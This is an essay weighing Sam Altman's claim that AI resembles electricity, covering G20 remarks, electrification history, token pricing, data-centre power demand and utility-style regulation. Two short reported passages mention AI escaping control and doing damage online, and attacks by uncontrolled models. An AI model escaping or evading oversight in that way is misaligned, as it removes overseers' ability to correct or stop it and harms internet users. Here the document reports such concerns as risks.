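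The fullest account of the talk is Infobae's *Altman dijo que usar la IA "no es negociable"* (2026). Altman first admitted that he was biased and was defending his own business. He said electricity had also brought complications and taken time to become safe, but people now flip a switch and expect light. He predicted that within a decade they would expect AI everywhere and talk about it less. He said each government could write its own rules, and could rent computing capacity abroad if it didn't want data centres at home.

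Lutnick asked who would supply the context, since a household with the world's cleverest people at its service gains little if it doesn't know what to ask them. Altman replied that OpenAI would provide the engine and users would have to decide which problems to apply it to. He doubted that OpenAI would be any good at choosing the problems.

He also warned that "some things are gonna go very wrong with cybersecurity unless people act quite urgently", according to IANS, and mentioned biosecurity and the danger that a few people or firms would control AI. He thought that if computing power stayed scarce, the rich would outbid everyone else for it. He said that fire had burned down whole cities before people learned to handle it, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks* quotes him as saying that "worry is warranted". According to Infobae, he expected that if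 governments and companies managed these risks badly, societies would adopt AI more slowly and less fully than people deserved. He therefore accepted that countries might hold back, though he would regard it as a loss.

The ministers did not go as far as Altman. In the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), they aim to apply existing sector rules where they can and to write new ones only to fill gaps. They also aim to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", among other factors. No matching principle covers the drawbacks of adopting too early, although another asks for a balance of risks and opportunities where appropriate. All the G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the text, which the United States proposed and the group's leaders are to consider later in the year, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο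 για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The principles are non-binding, as The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported. The same article described them as a call to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text has no such clause.

The principles recommend drawing lessons from "mature technologies" but do not mention electricity. In a longer statement, the G20 ministers said they would run AI pilots in public services and use the results to decide "whether and how" to invest in expanding them. They also reserved each country's right to make its own policy.

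Altman again compared AI to electricity in a Vanity Fair interview published in early October. He said that if history books mentioned him, he would like them to describe AI as something people had been given, a new fire or electricity, rather than something that just happened to them. Spider's Web's *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości* (2026) reports that he contrasted this with a future in which a few people who worship a machine god decide what everyone else may have. The interviewer summed up his vision as "Prometheus", and Altman repeated the word.

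He described two disasters to steer between: the concentration of AI in a few hands, and an accident in which AI escaped, did damage on the internet and could not be brought under control, as Infobae's *Hace cosas que no entendemos y no sabemos cómo detenerla* (2026) also reported. He thought society would have to tolerate some serious cyber incidents in return for the freedom that open-weight models bring. He said of cooperation between AI companies over safety that "we may have a window of public support to do it", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully'*.

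The interview is somewhat inconsistent with the speech. People can decline a gift, but Altman had told the ministers that they could not decline AI. According to Spider's Web, he also told Vanity Fair that OpenAI had judged one of its own models, Astra 6.1, too risky to release as planned. OpenAI held back that system with no intention of giving up AI, and governments can also refuse a particular system without refusing AI altogether.

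### Testing the argument

Altman did not set out his reasoning in full. It seems to need four steps:

1. Electricity was indispensable, so a country that refused it would have been ruined.
2. AI resembles electricity in whatever made electricity indispensable.
3. Refusing AI would therefore be ruinous.
4. Adopting AI is therefore not open to choice.

No country refused electricity outright, so there is no direct evidence of what would have happened to one that did. The claim is still very plausible for a modern country, whose hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks all need electricity. It is less obvious for the period Altman had in mind, since American factories made their large gains from electricity only in the 1920s. A country that waited ten years to electrify would probably have lost much less than one that never did.

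The Old Order Amish, a Christian community in North America, have come closest to refusing electricity. Most of their churches forbid members to connect their homes to the public grid. The Amish population has grown from about 6,000 in 1900 to around 400,000 today. But they live in an electrified country that defends them, treats them in its hospitals and buys their furniture. Their experience shows that a community can refuse much of a technology while its neighbours use it, but it provides little evidence about whether a whole country could.

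Access to electricity does not make people richer by itself, either. In an experiment across 150 rural communities in western Kenya, the economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered subsidised grid connections to households in randomly chosen communities and compared them with households in the remaining communities. "Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification" (2020) reports no meaningful gains in income, health or schooling over the following few years. Most of the households were poor and bought few appliances. The experiment covered homes, not factories or hospitals, and a longer study might find larger gains. Still, the result is a reason not to count electricity connections, or AI subscriptions, as benefits in themselves.

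The comparison with AI is harder to defend. Electricity became indispensable because people built so much that could not run without it. Relatively little depends on AI in that way so far. If every AI model stopped working tomorrow, programmers would lose a great deal, while the executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week would mostly be inconvenienced. This could change quickly, for instance if companies come to rely on software that only AI can maintain. A country might then need AI partly because it had adopted it.

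A country could also be ruined by falling behind its rivals. At the same meeting in Chapel Hill, Elon Musk predicted that AI would make the world economy 20 to 30% larger, according to ETV Bharat's *Tech Executives Sing Praises Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A country that missed all of that gain would end up about a fifth poorer than it could have been. That would be a serious loss, but output per head in France is already further below the American level than that, and few people would call France ruined. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forecast a much larger effect, with human-level AI having ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, or if AI comes to decide wars, refusing it could well be ruinous. The argument therefore depends on how powerful AI will become, and we can't learn that from the history of electricity.

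Delaying the adoption of AI might not be ruinous, even if refusing it permanently would be. A country that waits can often buy a cheaper and safer version later. Waiting does more harm if the early adopters' lead keeps growing, which is most likely among the companies that develop AI, since better models may help them build the next ones. It is less clear that a hospital that starts using AI in 2030 will be permanently behind one that started in 2026.

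### Choices about electricity

The argument's last step, from the claim that refusing AI would be ruinous to the claim that there is no choice about it, conflicts with how countries electrified. They chose who would own the system. France nationalised most of its electricity industry in 1946 and Britain followed in 1948, while private companies continued to serve most customers in the United States. Governments also set safety rules and influenced how fast the lines spread and whom they reached.

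American farms are the best-known example. In the mid-1930s about 90% of city homes had electricity, but only about 11% of farms got it from a power line. Engineers knew how to run a line to a farm, but rural lines often cost private companies up to $2,000 a mile. At that price, with three farms to the mile, the line alone cost more than $650 a farm. Companies commonly asked farmers to pay for it. In 1935 a committee of utility executives told the government that very few farms that needed electricity for major farm work still lacked it.

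President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration that May, and Congress gave it a firmer legal basis in 1936. The agency lent money at low interest for up to 25 years, mostly to cooperatives that farmers set up and owned. Simpler, standardised designs brought the cost of many lines below $1,000 a mile. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, nearly 80% by 1950 and more than 90% by the mid-1950s. "Flip the Switch" (2015), a study of the programme's first five years by the economists Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback, found that the loans helped to support crop output and land values but had much smaller effects on the rest of the local economy.

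Electricity was thus useful to farmers for decades before most of them could get it. The timing depended first on what the companies thought would be profitable, and then on a political decision to lend money, rather than on the technology's merits.

A defender of Altman could reply that these were all choices about how to electrify, and that nobody in Washington in 1935 proposed permanently denying farms electricity. Altman himself allowed for such choices when he left rules and data centres to each country. The reply is fair, but it makes his claim much weaker. If "not negotiable" rules out only a permanent ban on every use of AI, hardly any government disagrees, and the claim doesn't settle how fast to adopt AI, for which purposes, or from whom. Others at the meeting went further. ETV Bharat summarised the executives' common message as saying that huge investments in infrastructure were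 non-negotiable and that overregulation was a greater threat than the technology. The history of electrification doesn't support either claim.

Countries have also decided whether to adopt particular parts of electrification. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in November 1978 its voters decided, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to start it up. Austria remained prosperous and had plenty of electricity. A government that welcomes AI translation but keeps AI out of criminal sentencing would be making a similar choice. It would have more such choices than Austria did, because "AI" covers many different systems and uses, whereas current is the same whichever power station produces it.

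### Whether adopting AI gives a firm an advantage

The comparison with electricity has led to opposite advice for firms. Ng gave one side in "Hiring Your First Chief AI Officer", a 2016 article for *Harvard Business Review*. Electricity was once so complicated, he wrote, that many companies hired a vice-president of electricity. They had to choose between alternating and direct current, and among voltages and prices, and then work out what to do with the power. He recommended that companies with plenty of data but little knowledge of AI appoint a chief AI officer, who would build a central team and help the business units use it. He wrote that companies that had planned early for the internet now had an advantage, and he expected people to say the same of AI within five years.

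Nicholas Carr drew nearly the opposite conclusion from electricity. In "IT Doesn't Matter", published in the same magazine in 2003, he argued that a resource gives a company a lasting advantage only if it is scarce. Railways and electric power gave an advantage to the firms that used them first or best, while access was limited and few firms knew how to use them well. Once everyone could buy them, they became a cost of doing business. Carr thought information technology had reached that point. He advised managers to spend less on it, let others try new systems first, and worry more about failures and security than about missed opportunities.

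Nicholas Carr's evidence included a study by the consultancy Alinean of 7,500 large American companies. The 25 with the best economic returns spent 0.8% of their revenue on information technology, while the typical company spent 3.7%. This doesn't show that spending less caused the higher returns, since well-run companies may be careful with all their spending and some profitable industries need few computers. Carr argued for buying computing as a service in his book *The Big Switch* (2008).

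Carr's view is compatible with the claim that firms must adopt AI. IANS reported that Altman, at the G20 meeting, described a laundromat operator who used ChatGPT for marketing, contract advice and dealing with suppliers. Suppose this saves him a dollar on each wash, and he has four competitors who had the same costs as he did before he used AI. While he is the only one using AI, he can keep the dollar as profit or cut his price and win customers. Once the others adopt it too, competition will push all their prices down by about a dollar. A laundromat without AI would then lose money, and those with it would earn roughly what they earned before. All five have to adopt AI, and the customers get most of the benefit.

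The strongest objection to Carr is that rivals can buy the same technology but not the same way of working. John Seely Brown and John Hagel made this point in a letter replying to his article. Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson later found that the gap between leading and trailing companies had widened most in American industries that spent heavily on information technology ("Investing in the IT That Makes a Competitive Difference", 2008). That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers had become like mains electricity. It better fits the history of electrified factories, where anyone could buy the current but the gain depended on rebuilding the factory.

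Whether Carr's or Ng's advice is better for AI depends on what happens to early adopters' lead once competitors have equally good models. If their extra profits disappear within a year or two, Carr's advice is better, and a firm can safely let others make the expensive mistakes. If the lead lasts, and is largest where firms have data that nobody else holds or have reorganised their work, Ng's advice is better. AI's small effect on profits so far fits Carr's argument, but it also fits Ng's, because the early years of reorganisation are costly. Carr's argument would also fail wherever suppliers gave their best models to only some customers, because those models would then be scarce.

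Companies once had vice-presidents of electricity, but the job disappeared when electricity became routine. This suggests that a chief AI officer may be worth having for a while, even if the advantage from AI doesn't last.

### National strategy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the most developed argument that countries should care about adoption. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than from dominating a new industry. Many other accounts of how great powers rise emphasize that dominance, which lets a country collect the profits while its rivals catch up. In Ding's view, the country that spreads a technology best need not have invented it, but it does need a wide base of ordinary engineers, and schools and professional bodies that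 keep their skills up to date. He calls this "skill infrastructure".

One of Ding's cases covers about 1870 to 1914. Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, and Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, who carried the methods from one industry to the next. Electricity plays a smaller part in his explanation because it reached most factories too late. In a more recent case, Japan led in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry by the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computer use spread more widely.

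Ding's theory supports Altman's view that countries should use AI, but not the urgency. The process Ding describes takes decades, and the main policies that follow from it are training and help for ordinary firms. Like anyone studying great powers, he has few cases to work with, and the United States had other advantages, including a huge domestic market. The theory would also be a worse guide to AI if models began to greatly speed up their own development. The country with the best model could then pull further ahead before others had finished learning to use the previous model.

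Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, emphasises production more. He calls data centres "AI factories" that take in electricity and produce tokens. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, he argued that every country should own the production of its own intelligence because its data contain its culture, history and common sense. Hürriyet Daily News reported that in Chapel Hill he told ministers to treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet, and said every country should build data centres for its own economy. Nvidia sells the processors used in these data centres. Altman, whose company sells access to models, told the same audience that renting capacity abroad was fine.

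Each of them recommended what his company sells, and the comparison with electricity can support either recommendation. Most countries generate most of their own power, but Luxembourg imports most of what it uses and is one of the richest countries in the world. The better argument for building at home is that a foreign supplier, or its government, might cut off access. InfoCom, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the US government had temporarily stopped two of Anthropic's models in June on security grounds. A foreign ministry or hospital that relied on them would have had no say in the decision. But a national data centre that runs an American company's model on imported chips has much the same problem. Running an open-weight model there would give more independence, though the chips would still come from abroad.

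A data centre also does nothing about the shortage of people who know what to ask for, which Lutnick raised with Altman. On Ding's account, that shortage matters more, and a middle-sized country with a limited budget would probably gain more from training engineers than from owning the machines they use.

A government can take the comparison seriously and still refuse particular uses of AI, as the European Union has done. The European Commission opened its 2018 strategy, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe", by likening AI's effects to those of the steam engine and electricity. The strategy called for more investment and wider adoption, but also for an ethical and legal framework. In 2024 the EU passed the AI Act, which bans some uses, including social scoring and, with exceptions, systems that infer the emotions of workers and pupils. InfoCom reported that in Chapel Hill the Commission's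 executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, supported innovation but warned about recent attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination.

China's policy comes closer to Ding's advice, though it appears to follow the example of the internet rather than electricity. The State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, and the name echoes the 2015 programme "Internet Plus". The plan aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are targets for diffusion, and Beijing set them without claiming that China must first have the best model. They share a weakness with most adoption figures, because officials could meet them with phones whose AI features few people use.

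## Selling AI by the meter

At an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock in Washington on 11 March 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI expected to sell intelligence the way utilities sell power and water, with customers buying it "from us on a meter" (Dellinger, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). He also wanted people to "just use it for everything" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). OpenAI would supply intelligence in bulk and leave the purpose to the buyer, as a power company does, though how far a buyer controls what a model does is a separate question.

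In the same conversation, Altman said it was important to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", an old phrase from the energy industry that he admitted "didn't quite work". The phrase also fits poorly with his first remark, because no one would meter something that cheap.

### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, coined the phrase "too cheap to meter" in a speech to science writers in New York on 16 September 1954. He thought it was not too much to expect that their children would have electricity that cheap at home, know of famines only from history, and live far longer than their parents. Strauss didn't name the energy source. Most people took him to mean ordinary nuclear reactors, though his son later said he meant fusion.

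Nuclear reactors didn't make electricity too cheap to meter, and fusion has yet to supply any household. Reactor fuel costs little per kilowatt-hour, but reactors are expensive to build, and in the United States they became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s as construction took longer and interest costs grew. Even if generation had been free, customers would have had to pay for the wires. American households still have meters, and in 2025 they paid about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

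Power that is "too cheap to meter" need not be free, because a supplier can stop measuring use and charge everyone a flat fee, as American telephone companies did for local calls. Most users of consumer chatbots already pay a fixed subscription or nothing. Flat fees work badly when some customers use vastly more than others, and AI agents make that easy because one customer can leave several of them running all night. When Anthropic announced weekly limits on its subscriptions in July 2025, it said that one customer on a $200 monthly plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models. To enforce a weekly limit, the company has to meter each customer's use even though the fee is fixed.

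### Karpathy's version

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, worked out the comparison in more detail in June 2025, in a talk called "Software Is Changing (Again)". He began with Ng's slogan. AI laboratories spend capital on training a model, which he likened to building the grid. They then pay running costs to deliver intelligence to customers, who pay per million tokens. These customers want what they want from a power company, namely a quick response, constant availability and steady quality. Some use a service such as OpenRouter to change from one model to another, much as a transfer switch moves a building from the grid to its own generator. When the leading models fail, Karpathy said, the world has an "intelligence brownout". (In a brownout, the voltage drops and the lights dim.)

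The comparison with power outages is useful because it highlights dependence on a supplier. A company that runs its customer service on one supplier's model has the same problem in an outage as a factory without a generator, and it can prepare in a similar way.

Training is a poorer match for the grid. Power lines last for decades, while developers usually replace a model within a year or two. Training also determines what a model can do, whereas the grid doesn't affect what customers do with the current. Karpathy also pointed out that several laboratories can serve the same customer because software takes up no physical space, which removes one of the usual reasons for a natural monopoly. He thought large language models resembled operating systems more than utilities.

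### Whether a token is like a kilowatt-hour

Unlike a kilowatt-hour, which is always 3.6 million joules of energy, a token has no fixed size. Each developer decides how its models split text into tokens, so two models can count the same page differently. The count also varies by language. *The African Language Tax* (2026) finds that, at a fixed price per token, the cost of handling the same meaning in different languages rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, its speakers pay about three times as much for the same content.

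Tokens also differ in price within a single bill. AI suppliers usually charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. They charge less for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and need not process again in full. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured all three for programming agents at the prices of one model, Kimi K3. With the model set to low effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the cost, while cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost.

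Token prices differ most between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, recorded list prices on 6 October 2026 that ranged from $0.40 to $50 per million output tokens. Electricity prices also vary, by country and by hour, but a kilowatt-hour does the same work at any price, whereas a more expensive token usually comes from a more capable model, which may need fewer tokens to finish the job.

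The next table shows an invented example. The last two rows assume that the customer can tell when an attempt has failed and tries again until one succeeds. The expected cost of a success is then the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. DoiT, a cloud-services company, recommends this measure.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $20 | $6 |
| Tokens needed for one attempt | 50,000 | 300,000 |
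| Cost of one attempt | $1.00 | $1.80 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 60% |
| Expected cost of a success | $1.11 | $3.00 |

Model B's tokens are 70% cheaper, but each attempt costs 80% more, and each success costs nearly three times as much. If the customer misses some failures, the gap widens, because someone has to clean up the mistakes later.

An expensive model can cost either less or more per task than a cheap one. A study of 246 tasks by the research firm AlphaSense found that expensive American models finished complex work for less money than cheap Chinese ones, according to the newsletter The Signal. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, however, a run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, and a run of the Chinese model GLM cost 5.5 cents. Some of the savings in that study probably came from doing less work. Models classed as "investigators" cost $1.97 per task on average, while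 those classed as early stoppers cost 15 cents. The buyer's decision to divide a task among several agents also multiplied the cost by between 1.7 and 4, depending on the type of model.

Some evidence suggests that tokens are becoming more alike. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and so can see what companies buy, found that the share of AI usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September. According to Fortune (2026), its chief economist concluded that tokens were starting to be priced like a commodity, as interchangeable as salt or wheat. This is probably right already for sorting emails, which dozens of models do well enough that the buyer can choose on price, but it isn't right for finding a subtle fault in a large program. Tokens are fungible only among models that can all do the job, so a buyer of AI, unlike a buyer of electricity, has to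 know the job before comparing prices.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Because tokens differ so much, "the price of AI" can mean several things, and they have moved in different directions.

The price of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Epoch AI found that the price per token at an equivalent level fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026 it estimated that the lowest price of reaching a given result was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Part of the saving comes from models that need fewer tokens. To get about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the price of the result fell by a factor of only about three, according to Epoch AI.

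The price of using the best available model has risen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined old price lists with records of how many tokens each model used on standard tests. They found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running frontier models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. At these rates, if running last year's best model through a test cost $100, the same score would cost $10 to $20 this year, and running this year's best model would cost $300 to $1,800. Newer models are often larger and write long chains of reasoning before they answer, both of which raise the cost. On one test of graduate-level science, about half of the measured progress went along with higher spending.

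Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, took a third approach and built a price index like those that statistical agencies publish. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. Developers mostly kept the prices of old models unchanged and released better ones at similar prices. After adjusting for capability, Zhu estimated that the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), with all of the fall coming in 2025.

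The first version of Zhu's paper, in August 2026, reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. The November revision withdrew this finding because Zhu had measured how many tokens each model used per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and had applied that measurement to all the earlier months. The revised figures can't show whether the price rose or fell.

Epoch's estimate is much higher than Zhu's mainly because Epoch follows the cheapest route to a result, while Zhu averages over all the models on sale. How much a customer saves depends on its willingness to switch models. A firm that keeps the same model saves very little, while one that regularly moves to the cheapest adequate model may get most of the saving Epoch found, minus the cost of testing each replacement. Electricity customers, by contrast, got lower prices without having to change anything.

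Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. It cited the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Customers are also giving AI longer jobs. An essay published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this explains the rise in cost per task, and that AI has not become more expensive relative to human labour. It estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks that they complete half the time. The real saving is smaller, because half the attempts fail and somebody has to check them all, but AI could still be cheaper after those costs.

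### Samuel Insull and the price of the busiest hour

Power companies learned early that a kilowatt-hour can cost very different amounts to supply. Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's secretary, took over the Chicago Edison company in 1892. Most of his customers wanted light on winter evenings, so the generators he needed for those hours stood idle for most of the day.

Suppose one kilowatt of generating plant costs $200 a year to own. A shop that draws 10 kilowatts for one hour each evening needs plant that costs $2,000 a year and uses 3,650 kilowatt-hours, so its plant costs about 55 cents per kilowatt-hour. A workshop that draws 10 kilowatts for ten hours a day needs the same plant but uses 36,500 kilowatt-hours, at about 5.5 cents each. A single price per kilowatt-hour would overcharge the workshop, which might then install its own steam engine.

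On a visit to Brighton, England, Insull learned of a meter invented by Arthur Wright that recorded a customer's highest demand as well as the total used. By the late 1890s Chicago Edison charged customers a high rate for enough kilowatt-hours to cover the cost of their share of the plant, and a much lower rate for the rest. Insull also looked for customers who needed power at different times. Streetcars needed it in the rush hours and factories during the day, while ice makers could run at night. Serving them all with the same generators raised the "load factor" (average demand divided by peak demand) and let him cut prices further.

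AI companies face the same problem with their chips and have begun to price accordingly. In August 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, started to charge twice as much at peak times for its V4-Pro model, $3.96 per million output tokens against $1.98 off-peak, according to The Signal. Other developers give discounts on work that can wait several hours. AI companies can also fill quiet hours with training, as Insull did with ice-making, and they have options he lacked. They can serve customers in Asia when it is night in America, because sending answers across an ocean costs much less than sending electricity. If demand still exceeds supply, they can make customers queue or send them to a smaller model, whereas a power company has to cut people off.

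Owners of AI data centres have much less time to earn back their money than owners of power stations. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and servers make up 60% of its total cost of ownership. Large technology companies usually write servers off over five or six years. Some investors, including Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argue that two or three years is more realistic for AI chips. A gas-fired power station commonly runs for 30 to 40 years, and American regulators have allowed some nuclear reactors to run for up to 80. Ignoring interest, $1 billion of chips that last five years costs $200 million a year, while a $1 billion power station that lasts 40 years costs $25 million a year, so an idle year is far more expensive for the owner of the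 chips.

Chips also age differently from power stations. An old power station makes the same kilowatt-hours as a new one, though it may burn more fuel. An old chip uses more electricity per token, and if a data centre can't get any more power, each old chip takes up electricity that a better one could use. For now, owners can keep old chips busy, because demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply, as Epoch AI observed in November 2026. If that changes, companies that borrowed to buy chips could be in trouble. According to Fortune, Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds could be vulnerable if token prices fall. When Insull's holding companies collapsed under their debts in 1932, his power stations kept working under new owners. Five-year-old chips would be worth much less to whoever took them over.

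### The electricity that AI uses

AI also needs literal electricity, and tokens can be converted into kilowatt-hours. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites estimates of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, so a million tokens take between 0.1 and 2 kilowatt-hours. At the household price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 2 to 34 cents. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) gives list prices per million output tokens of $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 87 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro before its August increase. Electricity is thus a very small part of what customers pay for an expensive model, though it may be a substantial part for a cheap one. Developers of frontier models can afford to pay more for power, but they have difficulty getting enough of it soon enough.

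Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and a December 2024 report by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected a share of between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. American power consumption barely grew for 15 years, then rose by about 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, according to *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The operator of most of the Texas grid had requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times its record demand. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. Real projects are still very large. OpenAI, for example, has an agreement for about eight gigawatts of computing capacity in southern Ohio. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly over existing lines, and says any more will require new power stations, including gas-fired ones.

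People who live near these projects worry about their bills. Altman complained at the BlackRock summit that data centres were "getting blamed" for higher electricity prices. Osmonbekov reported a Pew survey in which 67% of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres thought them mostly bad for household energy costs. The survey measured beliefs, not actual bills, which also depend on fuel prices, storms and the replacement of old lines.

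Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills in three main ways. First, they compete for a limited supply. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, generators bid in auctions to be available at peak times, and in July 2024 the price jumped from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt-day. The market's independent monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres. Second, the power company may build new lines for a data centre and spread the cost over all its customers. Third, a developer may cancel a project after the power company has built for it.

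Insull's reasoning suggests that new demand can also lower bills, because a customer who uses otherwise idle plant spreads the fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. In 2025 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, had tended to fall in the American states where demand grew fastest. OpenAI (2025) made a related claim in its infrastructure blueprint, saying that modernising the grid quickly would lower costs for households. A data centre tends to lower bills where the grid has spare capacity and to raise them where it doesn't. Current plans are so large that bills are more likely to rise than they were in the years the researchers studied.

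OpenAI responded to the dispute on 5 November 2026 with a National Community Compact, which it announced in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. Two days earlier, American voters had approved 39 measures that restrict data centres in some form, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*. OpenAI said it had planned the announcement before the election.

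OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its electricity and of the infrastructure its campuses need. It will also provide financial guarantees before major spending begins, to protect other customers if a project shrinks or fails, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*. The company will publish each site's water and electricity use. *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026) adds that the company will use less power at peak times and report publicly on its progress.

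These promises deal fairly directly with the costs of new lines and cancelled projects, but they do less about competition for supply. If a new campus raises the regional price of power from 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to 6, OpenAI can pay the higher price for all the power it uses, but households will pay it too. Anthropic's pledge of February 2026 is broader, since the company offers to cover price increases that result from its operations, though those increases are hard to identify. OpenAI's compact also applies only to future campuses that it both owns and operates. For the Ohio site, which SB Energy is developing, OpenAI has said that it will draw up a separate compact with local people. The commitments are voluntary, although OpenAI has asked lawmakers to turn similar ones into law.

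The promise to cut back at peak times could matter most, for Insull's reasons. A customer that switches off in the busiest hours needs little new generating plant. "Rethinking Load Growth" (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power stations if the new customers cut their use by an average of 0.25% over a year. This would work less well where power lines are already full. An owner who has paid for chips that last five years also wants to run them all the time, and AI users may want answers most on the hot afternoons when the grid is busiest.

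### Abundance and shortage

Altman promised to "flood the world with intelligence" while OpenAI was short of computing power. The company claims that it still doesn't have enough, and Sachin Katti, who oversees its supply, told Time that "we should have bought a lot more", Osmonbekov reported.

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that shortages of energy and network capacity will shrink the public's access to AI. It predicts that suppliers will ration AI through higher prices, usage limits and regional differences, and it proposes a legal right to access. To show how large demand could become, it calculates that 1.47 billion phone users each sending 60 AI requests a second would generate about 88 billion requests a second. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because few people have a use for 60 requests a second and the calculation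 assumes that everyone's demand peaks at the same time. Insull made his fortune because customers' demand peaks at different times. Phones can also run small models themselves. But the rationing methods the paper lists are plausible, and AI companies already use some of them.

Shortage and abundance can coexist if they apply to different things. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles in a year, and the computing needed for a given task falls to a fifth. Suppliers could then do ten times as many such tasks. If customers want only five times as many, prices will fall and the service will feel abundant. If they want twenty times as many, there will be queues, even though everybody gets more than before.

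Demand for electricity levelled off in rich countries because a household needs only so much light and heat. Demand for AI agents might not level off, since a company can keep giving them more work. But the work has to be worth paying for, and somebody has to use the results. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the planned expansion of computing capacity could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough for them to do.

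Altman's promise is most believable for things that AI can already do. The price of a given ability has been falling several-fold a year, and today's routine uses may well become cheap enough to include in a flat fee. The promise is less believable for frontier models, because each new generation has needed more computing to run and developers are short of chips and power. If this pattern continues, access to older models will be plentiful, but people will compete for the newest ones and the richest buyers will have the advantage, as Altman warned the G20 ministers.

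## Regulating AI as a public utility

If the richest buyers can outbid everyone else for the newest models, a government could regulate AI developers like power companies, which must serve poor households as well as steelworks. In *AI as a Public Utility*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) began with Altman's prediction that intelligence would become a utility and asked what that would mean legally. Altman had been talking about billing, but utility law also determines whom a company must serve, how much it may charge and whether it may close down.

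### What the law requires

An American public utility usually has four kinds of obligation, though the details vary by industry and state. One is the duty to serve. A power company can't turn away a customer in its territory because another would be more profitable, and it must build enough capacity to meet the demand it expects. An AI developer with this duty couldn't stop accepting new users when it ran short of chips, or reserve its best model for a few large clients.

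A utility must also treat similar customers alike, though it may charge customers different prices if they cost different amounts to serve, as Insull did with his high rate for peak demand. Equal treatment would matter most where an AI developer competes with its own customers. Without this rule, a developer that sells a legal-research product built on its own model could charge rival legal-research firms more for the model, or give them each new version a few months late.

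A utility's prices must be "just and reasonable", the phrase Congress used for interstate electricity sales in 1935. Traditionally the utility files its prices with a commission, publishes them, and may not charge anyone a different amount.

The commission also controls entry and exit. A new company has to show that the public needs its service, and an existing one needs permission to stop serving its customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. If OpenAI had been regulated as a public utility, it might have needed the commission's permission before removing the model.

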